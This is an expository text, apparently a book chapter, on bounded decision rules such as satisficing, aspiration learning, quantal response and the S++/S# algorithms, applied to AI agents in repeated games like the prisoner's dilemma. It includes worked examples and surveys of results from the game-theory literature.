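# Bounded Decision Rules for AI Agents That Interact with Other Agents

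## What a bounded choice rule is, and what changes when others also choose

A choice rule is a procedure that takes an agent's options and its knowledge of them, and returns an action or a probability for each action. The standard rule in economics and decision theory is to maximize expected utility. The agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how good it is, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option and takes the option with the largest sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry gives the example of a bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If money is all that matters, the bet is worth €5, but it is worth nothing if the chance of losing rises to two thirds.

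A bounded choice rule does less than full optimization. It may accept the first option that is good enough, aim at a target, err in a regular pattern or stop reasoning after a few steps. Economists and psychologists have used such rules for seventy years to explain what people do. AI researchers are also interested in them because an agent that stops at "good enough" might be safer and easier to predict than one that tries to get as much as it can. But AI agents share their surroundings with people and other AI agents, who also make choices. Little has been written about bounded rules in that setting, and *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) calls the use of good-enough rules in multi-agent decisions "underexplored".

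### Simon's house seller

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who helped found artificial intelligence. His paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) criticized the concept of "economic man", who is assumed to know all the options, rank every outcome and calculate which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that anybody performs these computations in a choice of any complexity. He roughly estimated that eight moves by each player from a middle-game chess position allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, but that a player who looks for a clearly good line and then checks the opponent's replies to it can examine fewer than 100.

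Simon's other example is a person selling a house, who settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price and takes the first offer above it. The threshold is the seller's aspiration level, and Simon named the behavior satisficing in 1956. Accepting $16,000 can be rational even though $25,000 would be better, because offers may come one at a time and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next.

Simon derived the best threshold for such a seller in an appendix. On any day, it equals the price the seller can expect to get by refusing today and setting the best thresholds from then on. To compute it, the seller needs the probability of every offer on every later day. A seller without that information can start with a high threshold, watch the offers and adjust it. Simon suggested, in terms he admitted were vague, that aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when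 they are hard to find.

Simon argued in 1955 against treating satisficing as maximizing with the effort of thinking factored in, because an agent generally doesn't know how much effort thinking will take and so can't weigh it. Many economists still treat satisficing this way, and Simon himself sometimes talked as if he did too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him describing people who satisfice because they "have not the wits to maximize".

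In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) reviewed more than sixty years of research and concluded that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when the agent knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities. But when nobody can list the outcomes in advance, or the computation is infeasible, a satisficing rule can beat an elaborate model. Facing another agent whose way of thinking is unknown looks much more like the second case.

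*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) analyzes a learning rule called RS, for an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions whose average payoffs it has to discover. The agent scores each action by multiplying the action's share of past trials by its average payoff minus the aspiration level. Suppose the level is 3 and two actions have both averaged 2, one over 90 trials and the other over 10. The scores are −0.9 and −0.1, so the agent chooses the less-tried action. If both have averaged 4, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent stays with the familiar one. The agent therefore keeps searching when payoffs are below the aspiration level and settles when they are above it. If no action can reach the level, the agent never settles.

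### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) entry. Two arrested accomplices must each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect). A payoff is the number a player receives from the outcome. The payoffs below are the most common in the literature, according to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2020). In each cell, player A's payoff comes first.

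| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy is a player's plan for choosing. In a single round, it is an action or a set of probabilities over actions. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff given the others' strategies. Against a cooperator, defecting gives 5 and cooperating gives 3. Against a defector, defecting gives 1 and cooperating gives 0. Defecting is therefore the best response to any strategy, and the only Nash equilibrium (a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest) is for both players to defect. Each then gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

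A security strategy is the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff. Cooperating can bring 0 and defecting always brings at least 1, so defecting is also the security strategy. In many other games, the best response and the security strategy differ, because only the best response depends on what the others do.

In a repeated game, the same players meet many times, and a strategy must specify a move after every possible history of play. One such strategy is to cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. John Nash described it when he commented on an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran in 1950. A player who defects against this strategy gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another, defecting doesn't raise a player's expected total, so two players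 who use this strategy are in a Nash equilibrium and cooperate in every round.

Cooperation breaks down when both players know which round is last. Neither has future cooperation to protect in that round, so both defect. That leaves nothing to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. With the same payoffs, cooperation can survive if the players are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), cite a theorem by Neyman that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists for such players as long as the number of states grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds.

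### The families of rule

Five families of bounded rule appear below. Under an aspiration rule, an agent keeps an action whose payoff is at least the aspiration level and otherwise looks for another. A top-k rule allows any of an agent's k best actions against what the others are doing, so top-1 is an ordinary best response. Under quantal response, an agent is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones, and the rationality parameter, λ, sets how sharply it favors the better ones. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player does not reason about others, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-ranked part of a range of actions that its designer already trusts.

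Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, point out that such models locate the bound differently. Quantal response treats it as error. The agent considers the right things but makes mistakes, more often when they reduce its payoff less. Level-k instead limits the agent's reasoning to a fixed number of steps. In the prisoner's dilemma, every player from level 1 up defects, so these levels can't be distinguished by their choices.

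### When the other side is choosing too

The offers for Simon's house do not depend on what the seller hopes to get. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, whether an action meets an aspiration level of 3 depends on the other player. If the other player cooperates, both actions are good enough. If the other player defects, neither is. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 3p on average and defecting yields 1 + 4p, so defecting is good enough when p is at least one half, and cooperating only when p is 1. A designer who sets the aspiration level without knowing the other player has therefore not determined which actions the agent will accept.

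The other player may also be learning, in which case each player's adjustments change the payoffs the other learns from. For example, an agent that cooperates and gets 3 is satisfied until its partner discovers that defecting yields 5. The agent's record of past payoffs then no longer reflects how its partner behaves. The RS rule and the house seller both rely on such records, which are useful only while the source of the payoffs stays the same.

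Other agents can also exploit a bounded rule. Suppose an agent keeps cooperating as long as its average payoff so far is at least 1.5. A partner who knows this can alternate between cooperating and defecting. The agent then receives 3, 0, 3, 0, and keeps cooperating because its average never drops below 1.5. The partner receives 3, 5, 3, 5, and averages 4, which is better than the 3 it would get from steady cooperation. A higher threshold limits this exploitation. At 2.4, the partner can defect in only one round in five without ending the agent's cooperation, and at 3 it can't defect at all. But an agent with a threshold of 3 gives up on cooperation after a single accidental defection, because no later run of 3s can bring its average back to 3.

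William Press and Freeman Dyson found a more general version of this problem. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (2013) recounts their proof that a player in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma who looks only at the previous round can force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. Some strategies that do this amount to extortion.

The problem remains even with more sophisticated learning. Over many rounds, a no-regret learner does about as well as the best single action would have done in hindsight, and many standard algorithms meet this test. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that, under mild assumptions, a player who knows the other side is such a learner can get arbitrarily close, per round, to its Stackelberg value. This is the payoff from announcing a strategy in advance and letting the other side best-respond,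 and it is never lower than the player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium.

Some no-regret learners are even easier to exploit. Many common algorithms nearly always play the action with the highest running total of payoffs. An opponent who knows these totals can predict and steer the learner's next move, and in some games where the learner has three or more actions, the opponent can earn more than the Stackelberg value this way. According to *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025), a seller in repeated auctions can use a buyer's reliance on such an algorithm to extract the full value of the trade.

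Deng and colleagues also found that a learner can defend itself by meeting a stricter standard called no-swap-regret. For each action it played, the learner must do about as well as if it had replaced that action with the best substitute every time. The other player can get no more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner.

In the prisoner's dilemma, even an ordinary no-regret learner is safe from exploitation, because in the long run it almost always defects. Defecting earns it 1 or 2 points more per round than cooperating. But two such learners do badly against each other, earning about 1 point each per round. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) notes that in some games both players gain when the learner uses an algorithm that the other can manipulate. A designer who cares only about preventing exploitation may therefore give up something worth more.

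### Describing agents and constraining them

Two questions apply to every rule in the chapters ahead. Does it describe how AI agents behave when several choose at once? Can a designer build it into an agent so that the agent's behavior stays predictable when nobody knows how rational the others are? Wright and Leyton-Brown note a similar ambiguity in game theory, where one can read an equilibrium as a prediction of how agents will play or as a claim about how rational agents ought to play.

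Showing that a rule predicts an agent's behavior does not show that the rule constrains it. Suppose a quantal-response model correctly predicts that a language model will defect in 80% of rounds. The fitted λ summarizes past behavior, but nothing in the language model holds it to 80% when the payoffs, the instructions or the partner change. Economists have long accepted models in which people act *as if* they were following a rule, however they actually decide. Such models may be fine for forecasting, but a constraint has to operate on the process that produces the action.

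The reverse inference also fails, because a designer can write a program that actually accepts any payoff of 3 or more and learn nothing from it about the trained systems it will meet. Russell and Subramanian complained in 1995 that satisficing was useful for description but had produced no general framework for design. They proposed looking for the best program that a given machine can run, because the program is what designers control.

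The source of a limit also matters. A chess program that plays a mediocre move because it ran out of time is limited by its computing speed, so a faster computer would loosen the limit. An agent that could find a better option but is programmed to stop at the first acceptable one is limited by its designer, and faster hardware doesn't change that. This second limit lasts only as long as the stopping rule stays in force, and somebody may profit from removing the rule.

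Today's AI agents already have limits of the first sort. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that they satisfice in Simon's sense, since they generally cannot compute the best course of action over all possible futures. Among the limits that people add, Foster distinguishes caps from budgets. An operating system, for example, enforces a memory cap from outside, whatever the program is trying to do. With a budget, the agent itself has to decide how much of its money or computing time a goal deserves, so a budget, unlike a cap, depends on the agent's judgment.

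Imposed limits are often partial as well. Service contracts usually set a minimum level of performance, and *Designing for Accountable Agents* describes an agent that must meet such a minimum on one measure while optimizing another. Anyone dealing with that agent should expect it to act as an ordinary maximizer on the second measure.

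## Two aspiration learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with a fixed aspiration level can find that level unattainable with one partner and can be exploited by another. An aspiration learner instead adjusts its level based on the payoffs it receives.

After each round, the agent compares its payoff with its aspiration level. If the payoff is at least as high, the agent repeats its action. Otherwise it switches to the other one. Then it moves the level toward the payoff:

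α(t+1) = wα(t) + (1 − w)r(t)

Here α(t) is the aspiration level in round t, r(t) is the payoff in that round, and w is a memory weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.5 moves the level halfway to the latest payoff. A weight of 0.99 moves it only 1% of the way, so the level reflects roughly the last hundred rounds.

The agent needs to know only its own actions and payoffs. It doesn't have to see the other player's moves, know the payoff table or even know that another player exists. Tit-for-tat needs more information because it copies the other player's previous move.

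*Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998) introduced the model that most later work starts from. In that model, dissatisfied players switch with a probability that depends on how far the payoff fell short of their aspiration. The examples below use a simpler version in which a dissatisfied player always switches.

### Three games worked by hand

The table follows one player through three games with w = 0.5. In the first two games, both players use the rule and start alike, so they always make the same move. Each cell gives the player's aspiration level, then its move and payoff.

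| Round | Both start at 4 and defect | Both start at 0.5 and defect | Learner starts at 2 and cooperates, partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4: defect, gets 1 | 0.5: defect, gets 1 | 2: cooperate, gets 0 |
| 2 | 2.5: cooperate, gets 3 | 0.75: defect, gets 1 | 1: defect, gets 1 |
| 3 | 2.75: cooperate, gets 3 | 0.875: defect, gets 1 | 1: defect, gets 1 |
| 4 | 2.875: cooperate, gets 3 | 0.9375: defect, gets 1 | 1: defect, gets 1 |

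When both players start with an aspiration level of 4, a payoff of 1 is too low, so both switch to cooperation and their levels drop to 2.5. A payoff of 3 is now high enough to satisfy them. Their levels rise toward 3 but never exceed it, so both players cooperate from then on.

Players who start with an aspiration level of 0.5 are immediately satisfied with a payoff of 1, so they defect forever. Only the starting level is different from before, while the rule, the weight and the opening move are the same.

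Against a permanent defector, the learner gets 0, switches to defection and lowers its aspiration level to 1. Defecting gives it exactly 1, the best it can do against such a partner, so it stays there.

A player with a fixed aspiration level of 2 does worse. It repeats its move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1, a strategy known as win-stay, lose-shift, or Pavlov. Against a permanent defector, it alternates between cooperating, which gets it 0, and defecting, which gets it 1. It averages 0.5 per round, though it could guarantee itself at least 1 by always defecting. The defector alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3, the same as it would get from steady mutual cooperation, so it has no reason to change. A learner whose level moves stops cooperating once its level has fallen to 1, and the defector then gets only 1 per round.

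Win-stay, lose-shift does very well against a copy of itself, though. Tanabe and Masuda (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, sorted fixed aspiration levels into five ranges separated by the game's four payoffs (0, 1, 3 and 5). A player with a level below 0 changes its move only by accident. Between 0 and 1, it switches only after being exploited. Between 1 and 3, it plays win-stay, lose-shift. Between 3 and 5, it is satisfied only when it exploits the other player, and above 5 it switches every round. When players occasionally make mistakes, two players with levels between 1 and 3 reach mutual cooperation, and no other pairing does. A moving aspiration level can therefore help by bringing players into this range.

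It doesn't always do so, as the pair that starts at 0.5 shows. *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2001) found that such learning has two kinds of resting point. One is an outcome that gives each player at least its security level and can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. The other is a "protected" Nash equilibrium, where neither player would lose if the other changed its move. In the prisoner's dilemma, these are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the starting aspirations can determine which one the players reach.

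### How mistakes can help

Rare mistakes affect the two resting points differently. Suppose two learners have cooperated long enough that both aspiration levels are very close to 3, and then player A defects by accident. A gets 5 and is satisfied, so it defects again. B gets 0 and switches to defection. Both now get 1, which satisfies neither, so both return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. With the payoffs used here, they recover this way at any memory weight above one third.

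Now suppose the learners have settled into mutual defection, with levels of about 1, and w is 0.8. Player A cooperates by accident.

1. A gets 0 and goes back to defecting. B gets 5, and its level rises to 1.8.
2. Both defect and get 1. This satisfies A, whose level has dropped to 0.8, but not B, so B switches to cooperation.
3. B gets 0 and switches back. A gets 5, and its level rises to about 1.7.
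4. Both defect and get 1. B's level is still about 1.3, so neither player is satisfied, and both switch.
5. Both cooperate and get 3, and they continue from there.

After receiving 5, each player has an aspiration too high to be satisfied by the 1 from mutual defection. By Tanabe and Masuda's condition, this happens with the payoffs used here when w² exceeds one quarter, so w must be above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the same accident starts an endless cycle in which the players take turns exploiting each other, with a round of mutual defection in between, and each averages 1.75. In the game that Tanabe and Masuda simulated, mutual defection gives 2 instead of 1, and w must be above about 0.82.

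Karandikar and colleagues put the random disturbances in the aspiration level instead of the action. Occasionally a player's level "trembles", which means it moves randomly to a new value. A pair stuck in mutual defection can escape when one player's level jumps above 1. Karandikar and colleagues proved that if players update their aspirations slowly enough and trembles are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time. The result also covers some coordination games, in which players gain by matching their choices.

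The theorem is strong for such a simple rule because its result doesn't depend on where the players start. But it only describes the long run. Players may defect for a great many rounds before the right tremble moves them to cooperation, and a designer still has to find out how slowly aspirations must adjust for the result to hold.

*The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels* (Posch, Pichler and Sigmund, 1998) is more pessimistic. It examines when satisficing becomes optimizing in games with two players and two actions, and concludes that in many kinds of social interaction, rules based only on a player's own payoff are not enough. Part of the disagreement comes from how much the aspiration level reflects older payoffs. According to *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* (Masuda and Nakamura, 2018), Posch and colleagues showed that mutual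 cooperation is difficult when the aspiration level is just the previous round's payoff (w = 0). When the aspiration level updates very slowly, cooperation does become established, provided that the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is not too large.

### How slow, and how high to start

Masuda and Nakamura's simulations use the payoffs in this chapter. Each player adjusts its probability of cooperating rather than switching outright. The probability moves up or down depending on how far the last payoff was above or below the player's aspiration level, and a sensitivity setting determines how strongly the player reacts to that difference.

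Cooperation was common when players updated their aspirations slowly and reacted strongly. Players who reacted strongly usually switched actions after a single bad round, much as in the worked examples. An earlier model with weaker reactions produced far less cooperation. With the stronger reactions, cooperation reached a high level within 100 rounds, and it persisted at a somewhat lower level when players carried out the wrong action 10% of the time.

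Slower adjustment was not always better, however. With a weight above about 0.97, the aspiration level didn't have time to settle within 1,000 rounds, and the result depended heavily on its starting value. Players whose aspirations started between 1 and 3 cooperated, because they were practically playing win-stay, lose-shift, while the others cooperated much less. A theorem about long-run behavior can therefore be a poor guide to a 1,000-round interaction.

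A high starting aspiration level helps because it makes both players keep trying other moves, though it needn't be high for both. When both defect first, w is 0.5 and B starts at 0.5, they reach lasting cooperation in round 4 if A starts at 4, but fall into the cycle of taking turns exploiting each other if A starts at 2. Small changes in the settings can thus produce quite different behavior, even when both players follow the same deterministic rule.

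Slow updating also lowers a learner's payoff against an uncooperative partner. Against a permanent defector, a learner that starts with an aspiration of 4 and cooperates first settles on defection in round 4 if w = 0.5. If w = 0.99, it alternates between cooperation and defection for about 195 rounds, during which it averages half a point less per round than it would have by always defecting.

### More than two players and two actions

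In 2003, Stimpson and Goodrich, in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, took the rule beyond the two-player game. Each of N agents divides M units of a resource between a private goal and a group goal. An agent's payoff is

(average contribution − k × own contribution) / (M(1 − k))

where k is a number between 1/N and 1 that sets the value of keeping a unit. If everybody contributes everything, each agent gets 1. If nobody contributes, each gets 0. With two agents, one unit and k = 0.6, a lone defector gets 1.25 and a lone cooperator gets −0.25, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

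When there are many actions, a dissatisfied agent has no single alternative to switch to, so it chooses at random from all its actions. Two agents with high aspirations therefore search at random while their aspirations slowly fall. At some point, one agent can be satisfied by exploiting the other, but this rarely lasts because the exploited agent is dissatisfied and keeps changing its action. Full contribution by both is usually the first outcome that satisfies them both, and they stay with it once they reach it.

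Stimpson and Goodrich ran 500 games with two agents, starting levels between 1.5 and 2, and weights of 0.95 and 0.99. With few actions, the average payoff was close to that of full cooperation. It fell gradually as they added actions, mainly because pairs settled on fairly high but incomplete contributions. Adding agents lowered the average more. With ten agents and a moderate number of actions, it approached 0.5, the payoff from contributing at random, so the good two-player results should not be assumed to hold for larger groups.

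Other learning algorithms did worse in this game, even in pairs. Stimpson and Goodrich tested Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method that estimates how much each action is worth, and the Q-learners usually ended up defecting. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) later reported that Q-learners had a cooperation rate of 40% with two agents and 20% with ten. Learning from its own payoffs doesn't make an agent an aspiration learner, so a designer who wants one has to build it that way.

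The researchers also tried agents that estimate how the others will behave and then make a quantal response to that estimate. The estimates had no effect on the agents' choices, because contributing one more unit always lowers an agent's own payoff by the same amount, whatever the others do. With a higher rationality parameter, the agents more reliably chose the action that was better for themselves, and their average payoff fell. In a game with five agents and three units each, it was 0.5 when the parameter was 0, 0.36 when it was 1, and 0.012 when it was 10.

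Stimpson and Goodrich proved that an aspiration learner can protect itself when everyone else always defects. Its payoff is then 0 if it contributes nothing and negative if it contributes anything. If its aspiration level starts at 0 or higher, the level will fall, and for a period, only contributing nothing will satisfy the learner. But the level may fall too far before the learner tries that, and the learner could then settle for contributing one unit and stay exploited.

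Slow updating makes this period longer. It lasts at least log((M − 1)/M)/log(w) − 1 rounds, and in each round the learner has a 1 in M + 1 chance of finding the right action. With ten units and w = 0.99, that guarantees nine rounds and a success rate of at least 58%. With w = 0.999, it guarantees 104 rounds and a success rate above 99.99%, but the learner takes about ten times as long to settle. The problem doesn't arise in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because a learner whose aspiration starts above 0 is never satisfied with the 0 it gets for cooperating with a defector, so it always ends up defecting.

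They also report that agents that all use the rule will probably reach full cooperation if the weight is suitable and their starting aspirations are high and similar. Crandall and Goodrich extended the analysis to other games. They found that every two-player game with a finite table of fixed payoffs has some range of aspirations from which slow learners are likely to reach an efficient or nearly efficient outcome. A few larger games have no such range, including 0.38% of random games with three players, two actions and ten possible payoffs.

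### Coordination games and noisy payoffs

Guarantees for large groups are easier to obtain when the players' interests are more closely aligned. *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011) studied games with any number of players in which some outcomes are at least as good for every player as all the others. For example, each computer in a group might choose which links to maintain. Each computer benefits from being reachable from all the others, but links cost money, so the best network connects them all with the fewest links.

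Chasparis and colleagues studied players who experiment with a probability proportional to their dissatisfaction and whose aspirations occasionally tremble, or shift at random. They proved that a designer can make such players choose the best outcomes an arbitrarily large share of the time by making the trembles rare enough and the aspiration updates small enough. They describe this work as both extending and correcting the model of Karandikar and colleagues.

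The theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, but a lone defector gets 5, so cooperation is not the best outcome for everybody. No group of fewer than all four outcomes meets the theorem's condition. Two agents that share a goal but can't communicate could rely on the theorem, unlike two agents that are tempted to cheat each other.

Most of these results also assume that the same combination of actions always yields the same payoff. Random variation in payoffs is a serious problem for a learner that switches after any shortfall. If mutual cooperation yields 3 on average but a little more or less in each round, the aspiration level settles near 3, and the payoff falls below it in about half of all rounds. It should help to make the probability of switching depend on the size of the shortfall, since small shortfalls would rarely cause a switch.

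*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (Chasparis, 2025) describes an agent that keeps a probability for each action. The agent usually draws its next action from these probabilities, but occasionally picks one uniformly at random. The chosen action then becomes more likely, by an amount proportional to the payoff if the payoff met the aspiration level, and by a smaller amount if it fell short. A single unlucky payoff therefore changes little. The aspiration level changes more slowly than the probabilities.

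Part A, published in November 2025, proves that the long-run behavior of such agents can be worked out from a much simpler model with finitely many states. The proof allows bounded noise and any number of players and actions, but payoffs must be positive. Part B is to apply the method to a broad class of games in which players who improve their choices one at a time can always reach a pure Nash equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma belongs to this class, and its only equilibrium is mutual defection. An algorithm that reliably finds equilibria would therefore be the wrong choice for a designer who wants cooperation here, and so would a learning rule in which a player settles only when it has found a best response.

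### When only one player uses the rule

All the cooperative results above need both players to be aspiration learners, or something close to it. Masuda and Nakamura tested how close by giving one learner a weight of 0.7 and high sensitivity, and varying its partner's settings. The two mostly cooperated when their settings were similar. When the partner reacted only weakly to its payoffs, the two rarely cooperated, but the first learner avoided being exploited.

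They also paired the learner with players that follow fixed strategies, over 1,000 rounds with a 2% chance of mistakes. Against a permanent defector, it averaged about 1, which is roughly the most it could get. Against tit-for-tat, it averaged about 2.5, although steady cooperation would have earned it 3. The simpler switching rule illustrates why. If the learner defects by accident, it gets 5 and defects again, but tit-for-tat now defects too, so both get 1. The learner then switches to cooperation while tit-for-tat is still copying its last defection, and gets 0. It switches back to defection just as tit-for-tat returns to cooperation, so it gets 5 again, and the cycle of 5, 1 and 0 continues until another mistake breaks it. A more generous version of tit-for-tat, which forgives a defection one time in three, mostly cooperated with the learner. The later algorithms S++ and S# apply the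 aspiration test to whole strategies instead of single moves.

An opponent who understands the rule can try to manipulate it. Crandall and Goodrich call one such method "pumping". In their example, the learner has a safe action that yields 2 or 3 and a risky action that yields 4 or −9. The opponent lets the learner get 3 from the safe action until the learner's aspiration level is well above 2, then holds that action's payoff down to 2. The learner becomes dissatisfied, tries the risky action and gets −9. Once its aspiration level has dropped far enough for it to accept 2 again, the opponent repeats the process.

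Slow updating limits the damage because a few good rounds no longer raise the aspiration level by much. But in a version of the game with a third action, repeated pumping can leave the learner permanently satisfied with less than it could have secured. The opponent in these examples can see the learner's aspiration level and next move. An ordinary learning algorithm without this information also exploited the learner in the three-action game when w was 0.99, but not when it was 0.999.

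Pumping achieves much less in the prisoner's dilemma, at least against a learner that always switches when dissatisfied and starts with an aspiration level above 0. Whenever the partner gets 5, the learner gets 0 and defects in the next round, so the partner then gets at most 1. In the long run, the partner can't average more than 3, which is what it would get by cooperating.

The learner's long-run average payoff also has a lower bound. It equals the learner's average aspiration level, because the level is itself an average of past payoffs. Once play has settled down, the learner cooperates only when its level is above 1. If it cooperates and gets 0, its level is multiplied by w, and it then defects, which pays at least 1. The level therefore stays above w, and so does the long-run average payoff. With w = 0.99, no partner can hold the learner's average payoff much below the 1 it could secure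 by always defecting.

With this guarantee, a designer who knows nothing about the partner can predict how badly the agent will do at worst, although not whether it will cooperate. In games other than the prisoner's dilemma, the rule must be modified to give this guarantee against every opponent. Crandall and Goodrich proved that their modified rule, SALT, gives it in every game with a finite table of fixed payoffs. SALT occasionally resets its aspiration to levels that have brought high payoffs before, and two SALT agents still reach efficient or nearly efficient outcomes in most games.

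However, designers with competing interests may not choose the same settings. Napel (2002) simulated aspiration learners in a small bargaining game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. Players who were slow to lower their aspirations got better deals on average. Each designer therefore has a reason to make their own agent lower its aspirations more slowly than the other's, but the cooperative result that Stimpson and Goodrich report requires similar starting aspirations.

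The rule can also harm a partner that never retaliates. Against a player who always cooperates, Masuda and Nakamura's learner earned more than 4.5 per round, close to the maximum of 5. A single accidental defection is enough to earn it 5. Its aspiration level then rises above 3, so the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation falls short. The partner gets almost nothing, but the learner keeps defecting because it responds only to its own payoffs.

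## The S# algorithm and its games with people

An aspiration learner that judges single moves has trouble with any plan that needs several rounds to work, because it drops the plan after the first bad payoff. In *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, Crandall (2014) instead applied the aspiration test to whole strategies, in an algorithm called S++. The agent has a set of these strategies, called experts, and considers only those that could earn its aspiration level. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) added messages to S++ and called the result S#, pronounced "S sharp".

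### The experts

S++ needs the payoff table for both players, unlike the learners in the previous chapter, which needed only their own payoffs. It computes its experts from that table before the first round.

S# starts by looking for compromises. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can cooperate and get 3 each, or they can take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5. One player can also always cooperate, averaging 1.5, while the other defects every second round and averages 4. The version that Crandall and colleagues tested with people selects five compromises, some fair and some lopsided. From each it builds two experts, one that plays its part in the compromise and a trigger strategy that also punishes a partner who deviates.

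Suppose the compromise is mutual cooperation and the partner gains 2 points by defecting once. The trigger strategy then defects until the partner's total is lower than if it had cooperated. Each round of punishment gives the partner at least 2 points less than cooperation would, so the first round cancels the gain and the second leaves the partner worse off. Keeping to the compromise is therefore the partner's best response. The same threat can enforce the lopsided compromise, because a partner who refuses it averages about 1 point instead of 1.5.

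The set also includes the security strategy and a simple learner that predicts the partner's next move from the previous round and best-responds to the prediction.

### How S++ chooses

Once play begins, S++ repeats five steps.

1. It estimates each expert's potential, the highest average payoff it can expect from following that expert. For a trigger strategy, this is the payoff when the partner best-responds. In Crandall's 2014 version, an expert that only plays its part in a compromise has a potential of zero unless the partner already seems to be playing the other part.
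2. It drops every expert whose potential is below the aspiration level.
3. It picks one of the remaining experts. If the last one earned an average payoff R that met the aspiration level α, the agent keeps it. Otherwise the agent keeps it with probability (R/α)^m, where m is the number of rounds it was in use, and failing that chooses at random.
4. It follows the chosen expert for m rounds.
5. It updates its aspiration level with the averaging formula from the previous chapter, applied to m rounds at once: α(t+m) = w^m α(t) + (1 − w^m)R.

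Step 3 is an older aspiration rule called S, and the "++" refers mainly to the filter in step 2. Under S, the agent quickly abandons an expert that does badly. With an aspiration level of 3 and an average payoff of 1 over two rounds, the agent has a one in nine chance of keeping the expert.

The aspiration level starts at the highest potential of any expert. Suppose this is 4, the potential of the trigger strategy that demands the lopsided compromise. If the partner refuses and both players defect, the agent gets 1 per round. With w = 0.99, the value Crandall used, the level takes 41 rounds to fall below 3, and the agent can't propose mutual cooperation until then. If the partner accepts, the agent gets 3, which meets the level, so it stays with mutual cooperation. Crandall and colleagues call this tendency to stick with established cooperation loyalty.

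A high initial aspiration level can lower an agent's payoffs, for example against Bully, an algorithm that uses threats to enforce the compromise that is best for itself. The best reply to Bully is to give in. In some games, the experts that give in have low potential, so an agent with the filter doesn't try them until its aspiration level has dropped a long way.

Crandall's 2014 version also has a safety override that makes the agent play only its security strategy if its total payoff falls too far below what that strategy would have guaranteed. This ensures that the agent's long-run average is at least the security value against any partner. But Crandall set the permitted shortfall at 100, on a scale where the highest payoff in a round is 1. The override therefore can't take effect in the first 100 rounds of any game, or the first 500 of the prisoner's dilemma, so it gives no protection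 in a 50-round game with a person.

### The comparison of 25 algorithms

Crandall and colleagues compared S++ with 24 other algorithms in two-player games where each player has two actions. There are 144 such games if they are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes. The algorithms played games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, and the researchers ranked them on six measures: average payoff across all partners, how often an algorithm was the best choice against a particular partner, its worst relative score, and three measures of how well it survived in populations where successful algorithms spread or unsuccessful ones dropped out.

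S++ came first or second on every measure at every length. Every other algorithm ranked eighth or lower at least once. The table gives the best, average and worst ranks of some of the algorithms across the 18 rankings.

| Algorithm | Best | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Bully | 1 | 4.8 | 20 |
| S++ with simpler experts | 2 | 6.1 | 10 |
| S (no filter) | 3 | 6.4 | 10 |
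| EEE | 2 | 9.1 | 14 |
| EEE with simpler experts | 9 | 15.7 | 24 |
| Exp3 | 6 | 17.2 | 25 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 9 | 17.6 | 25 |
| Exp3 with simpler experts | 13 | 20.9 | 24 |

Win-stay, lose-shift does well in prisoner's dilemmas, but many of the 144 games are quite different, and the strategy doesn't adapt to its partner. Its average payoff ranked 9th in games of 100 rounds and 24th in games of 50,000.

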